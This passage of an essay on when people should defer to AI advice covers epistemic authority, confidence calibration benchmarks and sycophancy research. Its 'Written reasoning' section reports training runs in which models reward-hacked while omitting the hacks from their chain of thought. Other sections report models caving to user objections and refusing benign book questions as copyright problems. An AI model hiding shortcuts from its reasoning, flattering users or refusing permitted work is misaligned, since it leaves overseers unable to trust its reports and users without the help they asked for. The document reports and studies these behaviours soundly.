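Now suppose instead that you have no judgement of your own, but you know a fact that the AI never saw, and that this fact is 20 times as likely to turn up when the answer is no as when it is yes. Set against the AI's verdict alone, it makes the odds 9 to 20, which is about 31% for yes. The answer has flipped. These are the probabilities of yes that each approach gives you:

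| What you have besides the AI's yes | Strict preemption | Limited preemption | Full weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own judgement, on the same information, is no | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Your own judgement, on the same information, is yes | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| A fact the AI never saw favours no by 20 to 1 | 90% | 31% | 31% |

Strict preemption here means Zagzebski's original thesis, for someone who still regards the AI as an authority on the question.

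In the first two rows, every approach leads to the answer yes, and only the level of confidence differs. That difference can still affect what someone does. A surgeon who operates only when a diagnosis is at least 85% likely would operate in both cases if she deferred to the AI, because she would be 90% sure each time. If she weighed both verdicts, she would order another test whenever she disagreed with the AI. On these assumptions she would be right to, because the AI is correct in only 79% of the cases where they disagree, compared with 95% of those where they agree. Deferring would therefore make her too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree.

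To get this benefit, you have to know how reliable you are. Someone who is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 95% of the time would put the odds of yes at 9 to 19, or about 32%, and would reject an answer that has a 79% chance of being correct. Full weighing therefore suits a radiologist who has audited her own past readings. Most patients have no such record, and they would often do better to defer.

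In the last row, both limited preemption and full weighing allow the new fact to count, but it has to be strong to change the answer. If it favours no by less than 9 to 1, yes is still more likely. If the AI were 99% reliable, even the 20-to-1 fact would leave yes at about 83%. As AI systems become more accurate, fewer facts will justify overruling them.

### Whether a layperson can recognise the conditions

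Lange's account is useful only to people who can tell when one of his conditions holds. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes a related tension: laypeople have to use evidence to identify an authority, whom they are then supposed to believe because she is an authority. Two ordinary questions show the difficulty. One is whether the woman with the rash has lupus or, as her doctor thinks, a virus. The other is about a tenant who moved out two months before her lease ended. Her landlord has kept the deposit, and a chatbot assures her that he must return it.

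Domain mismatch is easier for the tenant to spot. Deposit rules vary from place to place, so if the answer cites the law of another country or state, she can see that it doesn't apply to her. The woman, by contrast, would have to find out whether anyone has tested her chatbot on patients who typed in their symptoms. If she finds no such test, Lange's default doesn't apply, because the chatbot hasn't earned recognition as an authority on her question.

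Neither of them can gather much evidence of bias or recurring error on her own, since each sees only a handful of answers. They may have heard that chatbots tend to agree with their users and sometimes invent court cases. If this general knowledge were enough to rule out deference, nobody would ever defer to any chatbot on any question. If it is not enough, they need error rates for questions like theirs, which have to come from testers. The tenant can at least check whether a case the chatbot cited exists, though she may not be able to tell whether it supports her.

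A **conflicting authority** is easy to notice but hard to assess. The woman knows that her doctor disagrees, but the condition applies only if the doctor is about as reliable as the chatbot, and she doesn't know how reliable either is. If each were independently right about 80% of such patients, their verdicts would cancel out and leave her with the odds she started with. If the landlord's lawyer tells the tenant that the landlord can keep the money, she can largely discount this, because the lawyer would probably argue the same whatever the law was. Disagreement from an adviser at a housing charity would be a much better reason not to defer.

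**Novel evidence** seems the condition most suited to laypeople, because they know their own circumstances better than any AI does, but it takes expertise to know which circumstances matter. Suppose the woman had looked after a nephew with slapped cheek disease, a childhood infection that can give adults a rash and weeks of joint pain. This would favour her doctor's diagnosis, and the doctor may have asked about it, but she might never think to tell the AI. The tenant may have left out a clause that lets the landlord deduct unpaid rent from the deposit, because she has never read her lease.

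She can fix this by giving the chatbot the whole document. The woman can't do the same with a physical examination, but she knows that her doctor examined her and the chatbot did not. That is a reason to think the chatbot lacked relevant evidence, and she can recognise it without medical knowledge.

Users and regulators could ask a chatbot which further facts would change its answer. If they then supply those facts, it would be better to do so in a new conversation and without saying which answer they hope for, because a changed answer may otherwise reflect the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

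A medicines agency that receives an AI-produced safety analysis is much better placed. It can demand the validation results, look for patterns of error across thousands of cases, and commission a second analysis from experts whose record it knows. Lange's conditions work well as a checklist for such an institution, or for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system.

At least one condition probably holds for the woman and the tenant, and they may never have had good reason to defer to the chatbot. If they don't defer, they still have no view on who is right, and they lack the numbers to work it out. They can act sensibly even so, because the woman can ask for the blood test and the tenant can take her lease to the housing charity.

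## The case against giving AI the standing of an expert

Preemptionists and defenders of the total evidence view both think an AI with a good enough record could be an authority. The third group denies that accuracy alone can make an AI an expert, although most of its members are happy for doctors and officials to use accurate AI systems as instruments.

### Whether an expert has to understand

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce thinks that experts are people who can advance their field by answering questions still in dispute, and that having more true beliefs than most people isn't enough for this. Croce imagines Emma, who has read an introductory medical textbook and lives in a closed community led by a faith healer. If being an expert only meant helping laypeople with questions they couldn't answer alone, Emma could be her community's expert in medicine.

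A chatbot might be only a much better-read Emma, but some AI systems do help to advance a field. The philosopher Duede notes that scientists have used deep-learning models to solve otherwise intractable problems. So the case against AI experts has to rest mostly on the claim that they lack understanding.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* against treating AI systems as experts. They use virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower. In their view, an expert needs intellectual abilities that AI systems don't show and a relation to understanding that these systems don't have. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) explain in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, understanding here means being able to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. An AI's predictions, however accurate,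 don't amount to such understanding. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, the argument implies that AI, including language models, has at most "weak authority" in certain contexts.

Ferrario and colleagues do allow that a person and an AI together can be an expert. If a radiologist makes an image-reading system part of how she works, the two form a "hybrid epistemic agent", and this pair is what a patient should trust.

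One reply is that a patient who wants a correct answer may not care whether its source appreciates that it is true. Kerasidou and Kerasidou attribute a similar thought to the bioethicist Alex London. Those who think an expert must understand her subject could answer that understanding helps her notice when a case is unusual or when her first idea was wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that a language model has no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim, even an accurate one.

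But engineers can build some of this into the system around the model. MAI-DxO, for example, has a role for arguing against the leading diagnosis. *Virtues for AI* goes further and treats all AI engineering as an attempt to create virtuous agents, one that has neglected intellectual virtues. The requirement of understanding is therefore unstable. If understanding means abilities such as catching one's own mistakes, testers can measure those abilities in an AI. If it means some inner grasp of the truth beyond those abilities, it is hard to see why a patient should give an answer less weight because the AI lacks that grasp.

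### Causes and correlations

Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise a different objection, specific to medicine. They adopt the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the method of inquiry she has mastered. She can tell a patient what would count as a good reason to believe a diagnosis, and how to find out more. Medical inquiry involves forming hypotheses from theory, testing them by experiment and looking for causes. A machine-learning system searches large amounts of data for correlations, without a theory of why they hold or any way to check its outputs against the world. They conclude that AI should be treated as one more medical tool, subordinate to medical practice, as long as medicine aims to explain why something is so.

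Mistaking a correlation for a cause can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, so that few of them die. A system that learned from the hospital's records would predict that these patients are likely to survive. The prediction would hold as long as the hospital kept sending them to intensive care, but if doctors took it as a reason to send them home, some would die.

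London offers the counterexample of lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to stabilise mood although nobody knows why it works. London argues that doctors' recommendations are often as opaque and as poorly grounded in theory as an AI's. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, partly through randomised trials. In their view, if something works, that is a practical reason to use it but not a reason to think one knows the truth.

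The appeal to trials supports London's position more than the position of those who make it. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes an improvement without showing how. Researchers can test an AI in the same way, by randomly assigning patients to doctors who use it and doctors who don't, and the result would be causal knowledge by medicine's own standards. So the argument is a good reason to require trials before an AI guides treatment, but a weak reason to rule out AI authority permanently.

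It also applies less to chatbots than to systems that learn only from patient records. A chatbot has learned from text that includes medicine's causal findings, and it can explain that in lupus the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. It did not run the studies behind that explanation, but the woman's doctor almost certainly didn't either.

### The analogy with human experts

The philosopher Amber Ross, quoted in *Can AI become an Expert?* (Kim, 2024), argues that people have no special reason to reject opaque AI if they accept human experts whose reasoning is also opaque to them. People believe specialists because they trust them and because institutions check that the specialists are genuine. Ross suggests using this practice as a guide for opaque AI.

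Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, argues against this kind of reasoning. She denies that experts and AI systems are entitled to the same blind trust just because both may be "black boxes" to a layperson. In the abstract for a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to descriptions of AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses", which make the systems sound like experts before anyone has argued that they are.

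Kim identifies two differences between human experts and AI that would support her view. First, a cardiologist's patients may not understand her reasoning, but other cardiologists can follow it and point out mistakes. Kim thinks that even specialists can judge an opaque AI only by indicators such as its accuracy. Second, people can guess roughly what another person is thinking. Kim borrows an example from the philosopher David Danks, in which a ball rolls into the road. A human driver slows down in case a child runs after it, but a self-driving car might see only an obstacle and swerve without slowing. A passenger who had watched the car drive well for months could still be wrong about why it swerved.

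Scientists do rely on instruments whose workings they can't inspect. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls the philosopher Paul Humphreys's comparison with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were impossible to follow in practice. The comparison answers the worry about opacity, but not the one about the ball. The physicists knew what they were simulating, whereas users may ask a chatbot questions that nobody has tested it on. Kim's point about colleagues is also weaker for chatbots than for image-reading systems, because a cardiologist can judge the reasons a chatbot gives, even though they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

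Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. In their view, it was meant to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that an AI is an expert, so her objections fail. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case in which the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" may overlap. Unlike a thermometer, for example, a chatbot can answer questions about its diagnosis, but testers can still check its accuracy as they would a thermometer's.

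If Majszak and Sartori are right, Ferrario and colleagues could be correct about expertise without settling whether a patient should believe an AI, because Lange's definition does not require an authority to be an expert.

### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody can strike a chatbot off the medical register or take it to court. Kim argues that being an expert includes accepting blame for bad advice and helping to repair the damage. The expert's profession must also punish misconduct, and it shares the blame if the misconduct is widespread. Developers have less control over what a complex AI does, which may leave a "responsibility gap" where nobody seems to be at fault.

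In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) finds a similar problem in research. Scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check, and most philosophers of science hold that such trust makes sense only between agents who can be held accountable for what they do. She argues that when an opaque AI does part of the work, nobody can vouch for that part.

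In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that people can take appropriate responsibility for systems they don't fully understand, and that human judgement is opaque in similar ways. *Of Opaque Oracles* gives the example of AlphaFold2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can rely on it without trusting anyone to understand its inner workings, if trustworthy researchers have tested its reliability.

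There is also the practical reply that a court can hold the developer liable. The patient might then get compensation, and the developer would have a reason to test the system properly. A developer can also correct a fault for every user at once, but until then the fault may affect every user.

Liability doesn't determine whether advice is true, however. A rheumatologist who retires and gives up her licence still knows as much about lupus as she did before, though she can no longer be struck off. Accountability isn't part of what makes someone knowledgeable, but it matters when a society decides who may advise the public, and it is some evidence that an adviser had reason to be careful.

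### The developer's interests

A developer may have a financial interest in which answers its training rewards. It might profit from answers that flatter users and bring them back, or from very cautious answers that protect it from lawsuits. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, which discusses software that writes up medical consultations, lists vendors' commercial use of patients' data among its concerns. This is evidence that vendors have an interest in the data, but it doesn't show that the software slants its notes.

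Doctors have financial interests, as AI developers do, but they also have a professional duty to their patients. The best defence of developers is that bias is easier to test for in a model. A tester can submit the same case a thousand times, changing only which company makes the recommended drug, whereas a doctor would soon notice the repetition. This works only if testers can access the version that patients use and repeat the test when the developer changes it. Without such tests, users have good reason to be wary when the developer stands to gain from a particular answer, but much less reason on other questions.

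### Value judgements in the advice

A recommendation often depends on values as well as facts. Suppose an AI puts the chance that a mole is cancerous at *p*, and has to recommend for or against a biopsy. If missing a cancer would be *k* times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the biopsy is worth doing when

*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If an AI's developer counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the AI should recommend a biopsy for any mole with more than a 5% chance of being cancerous. If the developer counts it as 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two systems could therefore both estimate that a mole has a 7% chance of being cancerous and still give opposite advice. A patient who defers to an AI's estimate of that chance has not agreed to let its developer decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

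Popowicz, as Kerasidou and Kerasidou present him, argues that doctors, too, should help a patient see what the good reasons are without replacing her judgement, because the right treatment for her depends partly on her life and what she cares about. In a passage that Peters quotes, Koskinen argues that researchers who can't explain a system's classifications can't guarantee that the value-relevant choices in them are acceptable.

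The obvious remedy is to separate the estimate from the value judgement. An AI can report the 7% and ask the patient how she feels about biopsies, which some doctors don't do. For a national screening programme, a public body can choose *k* and publish it. Some value judgements are harder to isolate. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns that scribes may filter out "nonclinical" content. A scribe could omit a patient's remark that she looks after a disabled husband and can't spend a week in hospital, and her doctor might never know it was missing.

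Of the three practical arguments, this one limits deference the most, because making the AI more accurate would not determine what *k* should be. But it applies equally to human experts, and it is not a reason against deferring to the AI on the facts.

### AI as a tool under a responsible person

Most people who hold this view would still let AI do a great deal. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expected doctors to keep their authority and remain responsible even if they delegated many clinical tasks to AI. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* gives the usual reason, which is that a clinician can't transfer her accountability to something incapable of ethical judgement. The obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* would use AI to help interpret recordings of a baby's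 heartbeat if it was reliable and they understood its limits, but they didn't regard it as an authority.

It is less clear what the responsible person has to do before adopting an AI's answer. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a study of trainee mathematics teachers, counts reliance on AI as professionally warranted only if the trainee can give a reason that doesn't rest on the AI's own confidence. This rule would also work elsewhere. An official at a medicines agency could meet it by checking an AI's safety analysis against the trial data, or by citing independent tests of the system on similar data, but not by pointing out how certain the analysis sounded. Lack and colleagues are a little more favourable to AI, and allow that it can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do.

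The woman with the rash could use her chatbot to read about lupus and prepare questions. She could also take its suggestion to her doctor, who can order the blood test and be held responsible for the decision. But if the chatbot disagrees with him, she shouldn't present that as disagreement from another expert.

Keeping a doctor in charge has a drawback if the AI is much better than the doctor. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that some of the hoped-for benefits depend on clinicians usually giving an extremely reliable AI's outputs more weight than their own judgement. A doctor who did this would be responsible for decisions she hardly ever had good reason to change.

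Some systems may not need a doctor for each case. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention a skin cancer detection system, approved by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, that can work autonomously. Anyone who insists that a person be responsible must either oppose that use or accept that this person can be whoever chose the system, checked its record and decided which patients it should assess. The second option is more plausible, since hospitals already take responsibility for laboratory machines in much the same way.

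## Whether an AI's confidence shows when it is right

Lange's four conditions for withholding deference are hard for a layperson to recognise. A chatbot could make them much easier to recognise by reporting low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. The low figure would then be a defeater that a layperson could notice without medical or legal knowledge.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

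If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A model discriminates if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. One gives 95% confidence every time, and another gives 70% every time. The third, the selective model, gives 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right. It gives 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right.

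The Brier score measures how well each model did. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all the answers. A lower score is better.

| Stated confidence | Total from right answers | Total from wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 70 × 0.05² = 0.18 | 30 × 0.95² = 27.08 | 0.27 |
| Always 70% | 70 × 0.30² = 6.30 | 30 × 0.70² = 14.70 | 0.21 |
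| 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 57 × 0.05² + 13 × 0.675² = 6.07 | 3 × 0.95² + 27 × 0.325² = 5.56 | 0.12 |

The model that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 30 answers are wrong. With the selective model, a user could accept the 60 answers given at 95% confidence, only three of which are wrong, and look elsewhere for answers to the other 40 questions.

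A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If its chance of being right is *p* and it states *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*. For the model that always gives 95%, the term is 0.25², or about 0.06, which is the difference between 0.27 and 0.21.

Researchers measure discrimination separately, with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The two models that never vary their confidence get 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the selective model gets about 0.86.

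### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote the questions without AI help, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 of each kind:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
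- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. If a model declined to answer, the team scored the refusal as a random guess at 25%. This mostly happened when a model treated the book questions as a copyright problem.

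Somebody who guesses at random among four options and always gives 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This sounds damning, but the yardstick is harsh on models of middling accuracy. In the example above, the model that always gives 70% also does worse than the random guesser, although it is right nearly three times as often. A fairer comparison is with the score that each model would have got by giving its own average accuracy every time, which the last column shows:

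| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always gave its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
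| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The other seven models scored between 0.121 and 0.183. Of the five that did worse than random guessing, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have done by giving the same confidence for every answer. Nearly all its answers had a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right.

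Of the two leaders in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came more from being right often, while Claude Opus 4.6 was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The latter ability is more useful to a user deciding which answers to check.

The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's score of 0.105 is impressive, but one person can't represent people in general. The reported accuracy of 70.5% is also doubtful, because the volunteer's scores on the four kinds of question average 66%.

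Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models gave about 25% confidence but were right far more often, presumably because some of the wrong options were unlikely. This kind of underconfidence leads users to check answers unnecessarily, whereas Flash-Lite's overconfidence on the puzzles and book questions would lead them to accept wrong answers.

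Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company and generation. Successive versions of Claude Opus scored 0.191, 0.149 and 0.103 (lower is better), so the stronger models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released since may well do better still. But Flash-Lite scored worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models, so users can't assume that a new model is better calibrated than the one it replaces.

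### Why stated confidence departs from accuracy

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) searched these activations for signs of whether the model would answer correctly. They studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and asked each model every question 50 times to measure its accuracy. They fitted a "linear probe", a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the researchers had not asked the model how confident it was.

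A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. If the model had based that confidence on the signal that tracked its accuracy, the two probes would probably have had similar weights. Their weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is only modest evidence by itself, because most pairs of directions in such a large space are close to a right angle.

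The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence. Adding the confidence direction to the activations of another model, Mistral-7B, raised its average stated confidence on maths questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 23%. Miao and Ungar also read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and shifted its stated confidence towards that estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So these models contained useful information about their own accuracy that didn't reach the user.

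The mismatch was worse when a model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. But the best models did well on ConfidenceBench, which also asked for both together, so this may mainly be a weakness of small models.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two models of 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly but with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, left everything else the same, and measured the model's confidence again. In some cases the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one. The researchers traced most of this difference to fewer than 0.6% of the model's internal connections. Damping ten components there cut one model's Brier score (lower is better) on a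 set of factual questions from 0.43 to 0.13.

An overconfident model could improve its Brier score just by lowering every confidence figure, so this result is mainly about calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while a probe of its activations reached 0.81.

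Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the models behind the most popular chatbots, because the companies don't release the weights. ConfidenceBench suggests that the gap is smaller in those models, at least on short questions.

### How training and grading reward guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. A developer who trains or selects models on such scores will end up with models that always answer. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

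Developers often train reasoning models in a similar way. Wang and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the model's reward depends only on whether its final answer is correct, so the reward is the same whether the answer is hesitant or confident. Miao and Ungar cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback raised models' stated confidence even closer to certainty.

One remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be the stated confidence. The reward is then

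*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A right answer at 95% confidence earns almost 1 point, and a wrong one loses about 0.9. A wrong answer at 5% confidence loses almost nothing, so the model can guess with little penalty if it reports low confidence.

When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward, its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. They attribute this to the model's habits before training, when fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 50%. This kind of training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already tries, and they prove that it pushes the model towards a confidence level in proportion to how often the model already uses that level. A model that gives 20% once in a thousand answers therefore learns very slowly when 20% is the right figure. After training, the model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard maths test than on an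 easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their solution is to show the model equal numbers of examples at each confidence level before reward-based training begins. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried, with little effect on accuracy. Overconfidence therefore seems to be something developers can reduce, not an unavoidable result of how language models work.

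### Hedging in ordinary prose

Most users never ask for a percentage, and they take an answer to be more certain when it lacks words like "probably" and "may". Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four leading models hedge when they should. The six scenarios were about organisations adopting generative AI, and each contained a correlation that couldn't establish a cause, for example because there was no comparison group. The prompt asked for academic scrutiny of the evidence in half of the 480 trials and for practical advice in the other half.

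In the academic trials, at least 92% of each model's responses included a warning that the evidence couldn't show cause and effect. In the practical trials, the rate was between 7% and 18%. When the practical prompts asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one response in 200 included the warning.

The evidence was equally weak in both settings, so readers of the practical advice could not have inferred anything from its lack of hedging. This is a serious problem for regulators, who usually ask what to do. An official might give a chatbot figures showing that inspected restaurants have fewer complaints, ask whether to fund more inspections, and receive a confident plan. The chatbot might have listed the weaknesses in the same figures if the official had asked for a critique.

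A single follow-up that asked the model to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the warnings back in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, so asking it is a quick and useful habit. However, the evidence was weak in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the same prompt would also produce doubts about good evidence. The official should therefore check whether the weakness the chatbot identifies is real, and not take the warning as proof that the evidence is weak.

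### Written reasoning

The steps a model writes out before its final answer may not reveal its uncertainty, because they don't always reflect how it reached that answer. Training can make them even less informative.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed reward hacking in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that works only on the test examples.

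During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the share of hacks mentioned stayed roughly the same.

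Like Google, Anthropic has trained models in this way, as described in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that future models could partly inherit the misleading reasoning if developers use the affected models to begin training them.

These cases involve cheating on tasks, not uncertainty about a diagnosis, but training that penalises a model for writing down its shortcuts could plausibly teach it to leave out its doubts too. Written steps that show no doubt are therefore only weak reassurance, though any doubt they do show is worth following up.

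Written reasoning is useful mainly as an argument that people can check. A tenant can look up a rule that the chatbot cites, and an accountant can redo its sums. Neither check depends on whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer.

### What happens when the user disagrees

A patient can test how sure a doctor is by objecting and seeing whether she backs down. This test is less reliable with a chatbot because chatbots tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Okumura cites research that traces sycophancy partly to how models are trained, using ratings from people who tend to prefer answers that match their expectations.

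Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then objected to the answers without offering evidence, in terms that ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false". Of the 32,340 replies, 65% kept the original claim, 18% softened it, 15% dropped it, and 1.5% replaced it with a different one.

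The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its answer. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance by apologising or praising the objection. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim. A user who reads "you're right, I'm sorry" should check whether the answer has changed.

Even a real change of answer is hard to interpret, because some models abandon their claims far more often than others. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Because GPT-5.2 hardly ever abandons a claim, the fact that it keeps one is little evidence that the claim is right.

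If models kept right answers more often than wrong ones when challenged, users could judge an answer partly by whether the model kept it. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its right answers after an objection and 60% of its wrong ones. An answer that starts with a 70% chance of being right then has about a 78% chance if the model keeps it and about a 37% chance if it doesn't. If the model keeps right and wrong answers equally often, the chance stays at 70% either way.

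Alnasser and colleagues didn't measure this difference. Two AI judges rated about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions as correct, which left few wrong answers to compare. They summarise an earlier study in which models reversed 46% of their answers when the user asked "are you sure?" Accuracy fell by 17% on average, so users in that study would have done better to keep the first answer.

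Models also often referred the user to a professional after an objection. They did so in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law, but only 14% about politics. Alnasser and colleagues note that health and law have obvious professionals to recommend. "See a doctor" may be good advice, but it mostly reflects the topic, so it is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

An opinion that the user gives before the model answers can also affect the answer. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind test in which researchers added plausible but wrong suggestions to a set of computer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and a warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. So if the woman with the rash tells her chatbot that her doctor suspects a virus, and it then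 gives the same diagnosis, she has learned very little about which diagnosis is right.

### Signals that users can rely on now

Stated confidence is the most useful of these signals, provided that the user asks for it as a percentage. The evidence is best for short questions with one definite answer, and for the strongest models. If such a model's stated confidence is close to the accuracy of guessing, the user should look for the answer elsewhere. A high figure deserves more caution, because it is useful only if someone has found that the model is usually right when it gives such figures on similar questions.

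A tenant could ask an AI how many days a landlord in her city has to return a deposit, and how likely the answer is to be correct. If the reply is 40%, she knows to look up the rule. She should probably do so even if it is 95%, because ConfidenceBench had no legal questions and checking takes a few minutes.

Stated confidence is much less informative for the woman with the rash, whose question is open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Unless somebody has tested the chatbot's confidence on questions like hers, being told it is 90% sure she has lupus gives her little reason to believe the chatbot over her doctor.

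Both women could also ask the same question several times in separate conversations, without mentioning earlier answers. If the answers vary, at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. In Cacioli's experiment, the number of correct answers out of ten separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but a user who doesn't know the right answer can count only how many agree. Gemma was wrong all ten times on more than a third of the questions, and wherever it repeated the same mistake, its consistency would have misled the user.

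A hospital or regulator can do better than any of this by testing the model on past cases from its own records. It would record the model's confidence in each answer and check how often the answers at each confidence level were right. The test has to be fairly large. If the model's confidence is 95% on 60 cases and 57 of those answers are right, its true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere between 86% and 98%. With 570 right out of 600, the range narrows to between 93% and 96%. The institution could then choose a confidence level below which it refers cases to a specialist instead of using the model's answer.

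## Whether ordinary users can tell good AI advice from bad

A hospital can test a model on its own past cases, but a patient or a tenant usually has only the answer itself. She has to judge its accuracy by its wording, its reasons and what she already knows. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how well people do this.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 301 people in the United States saw questions that a language model had answered and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. In the first experiment, participants saw the model's ordinary explanation for its answer. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had internally assigned to the answer,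 which users don't normally see.

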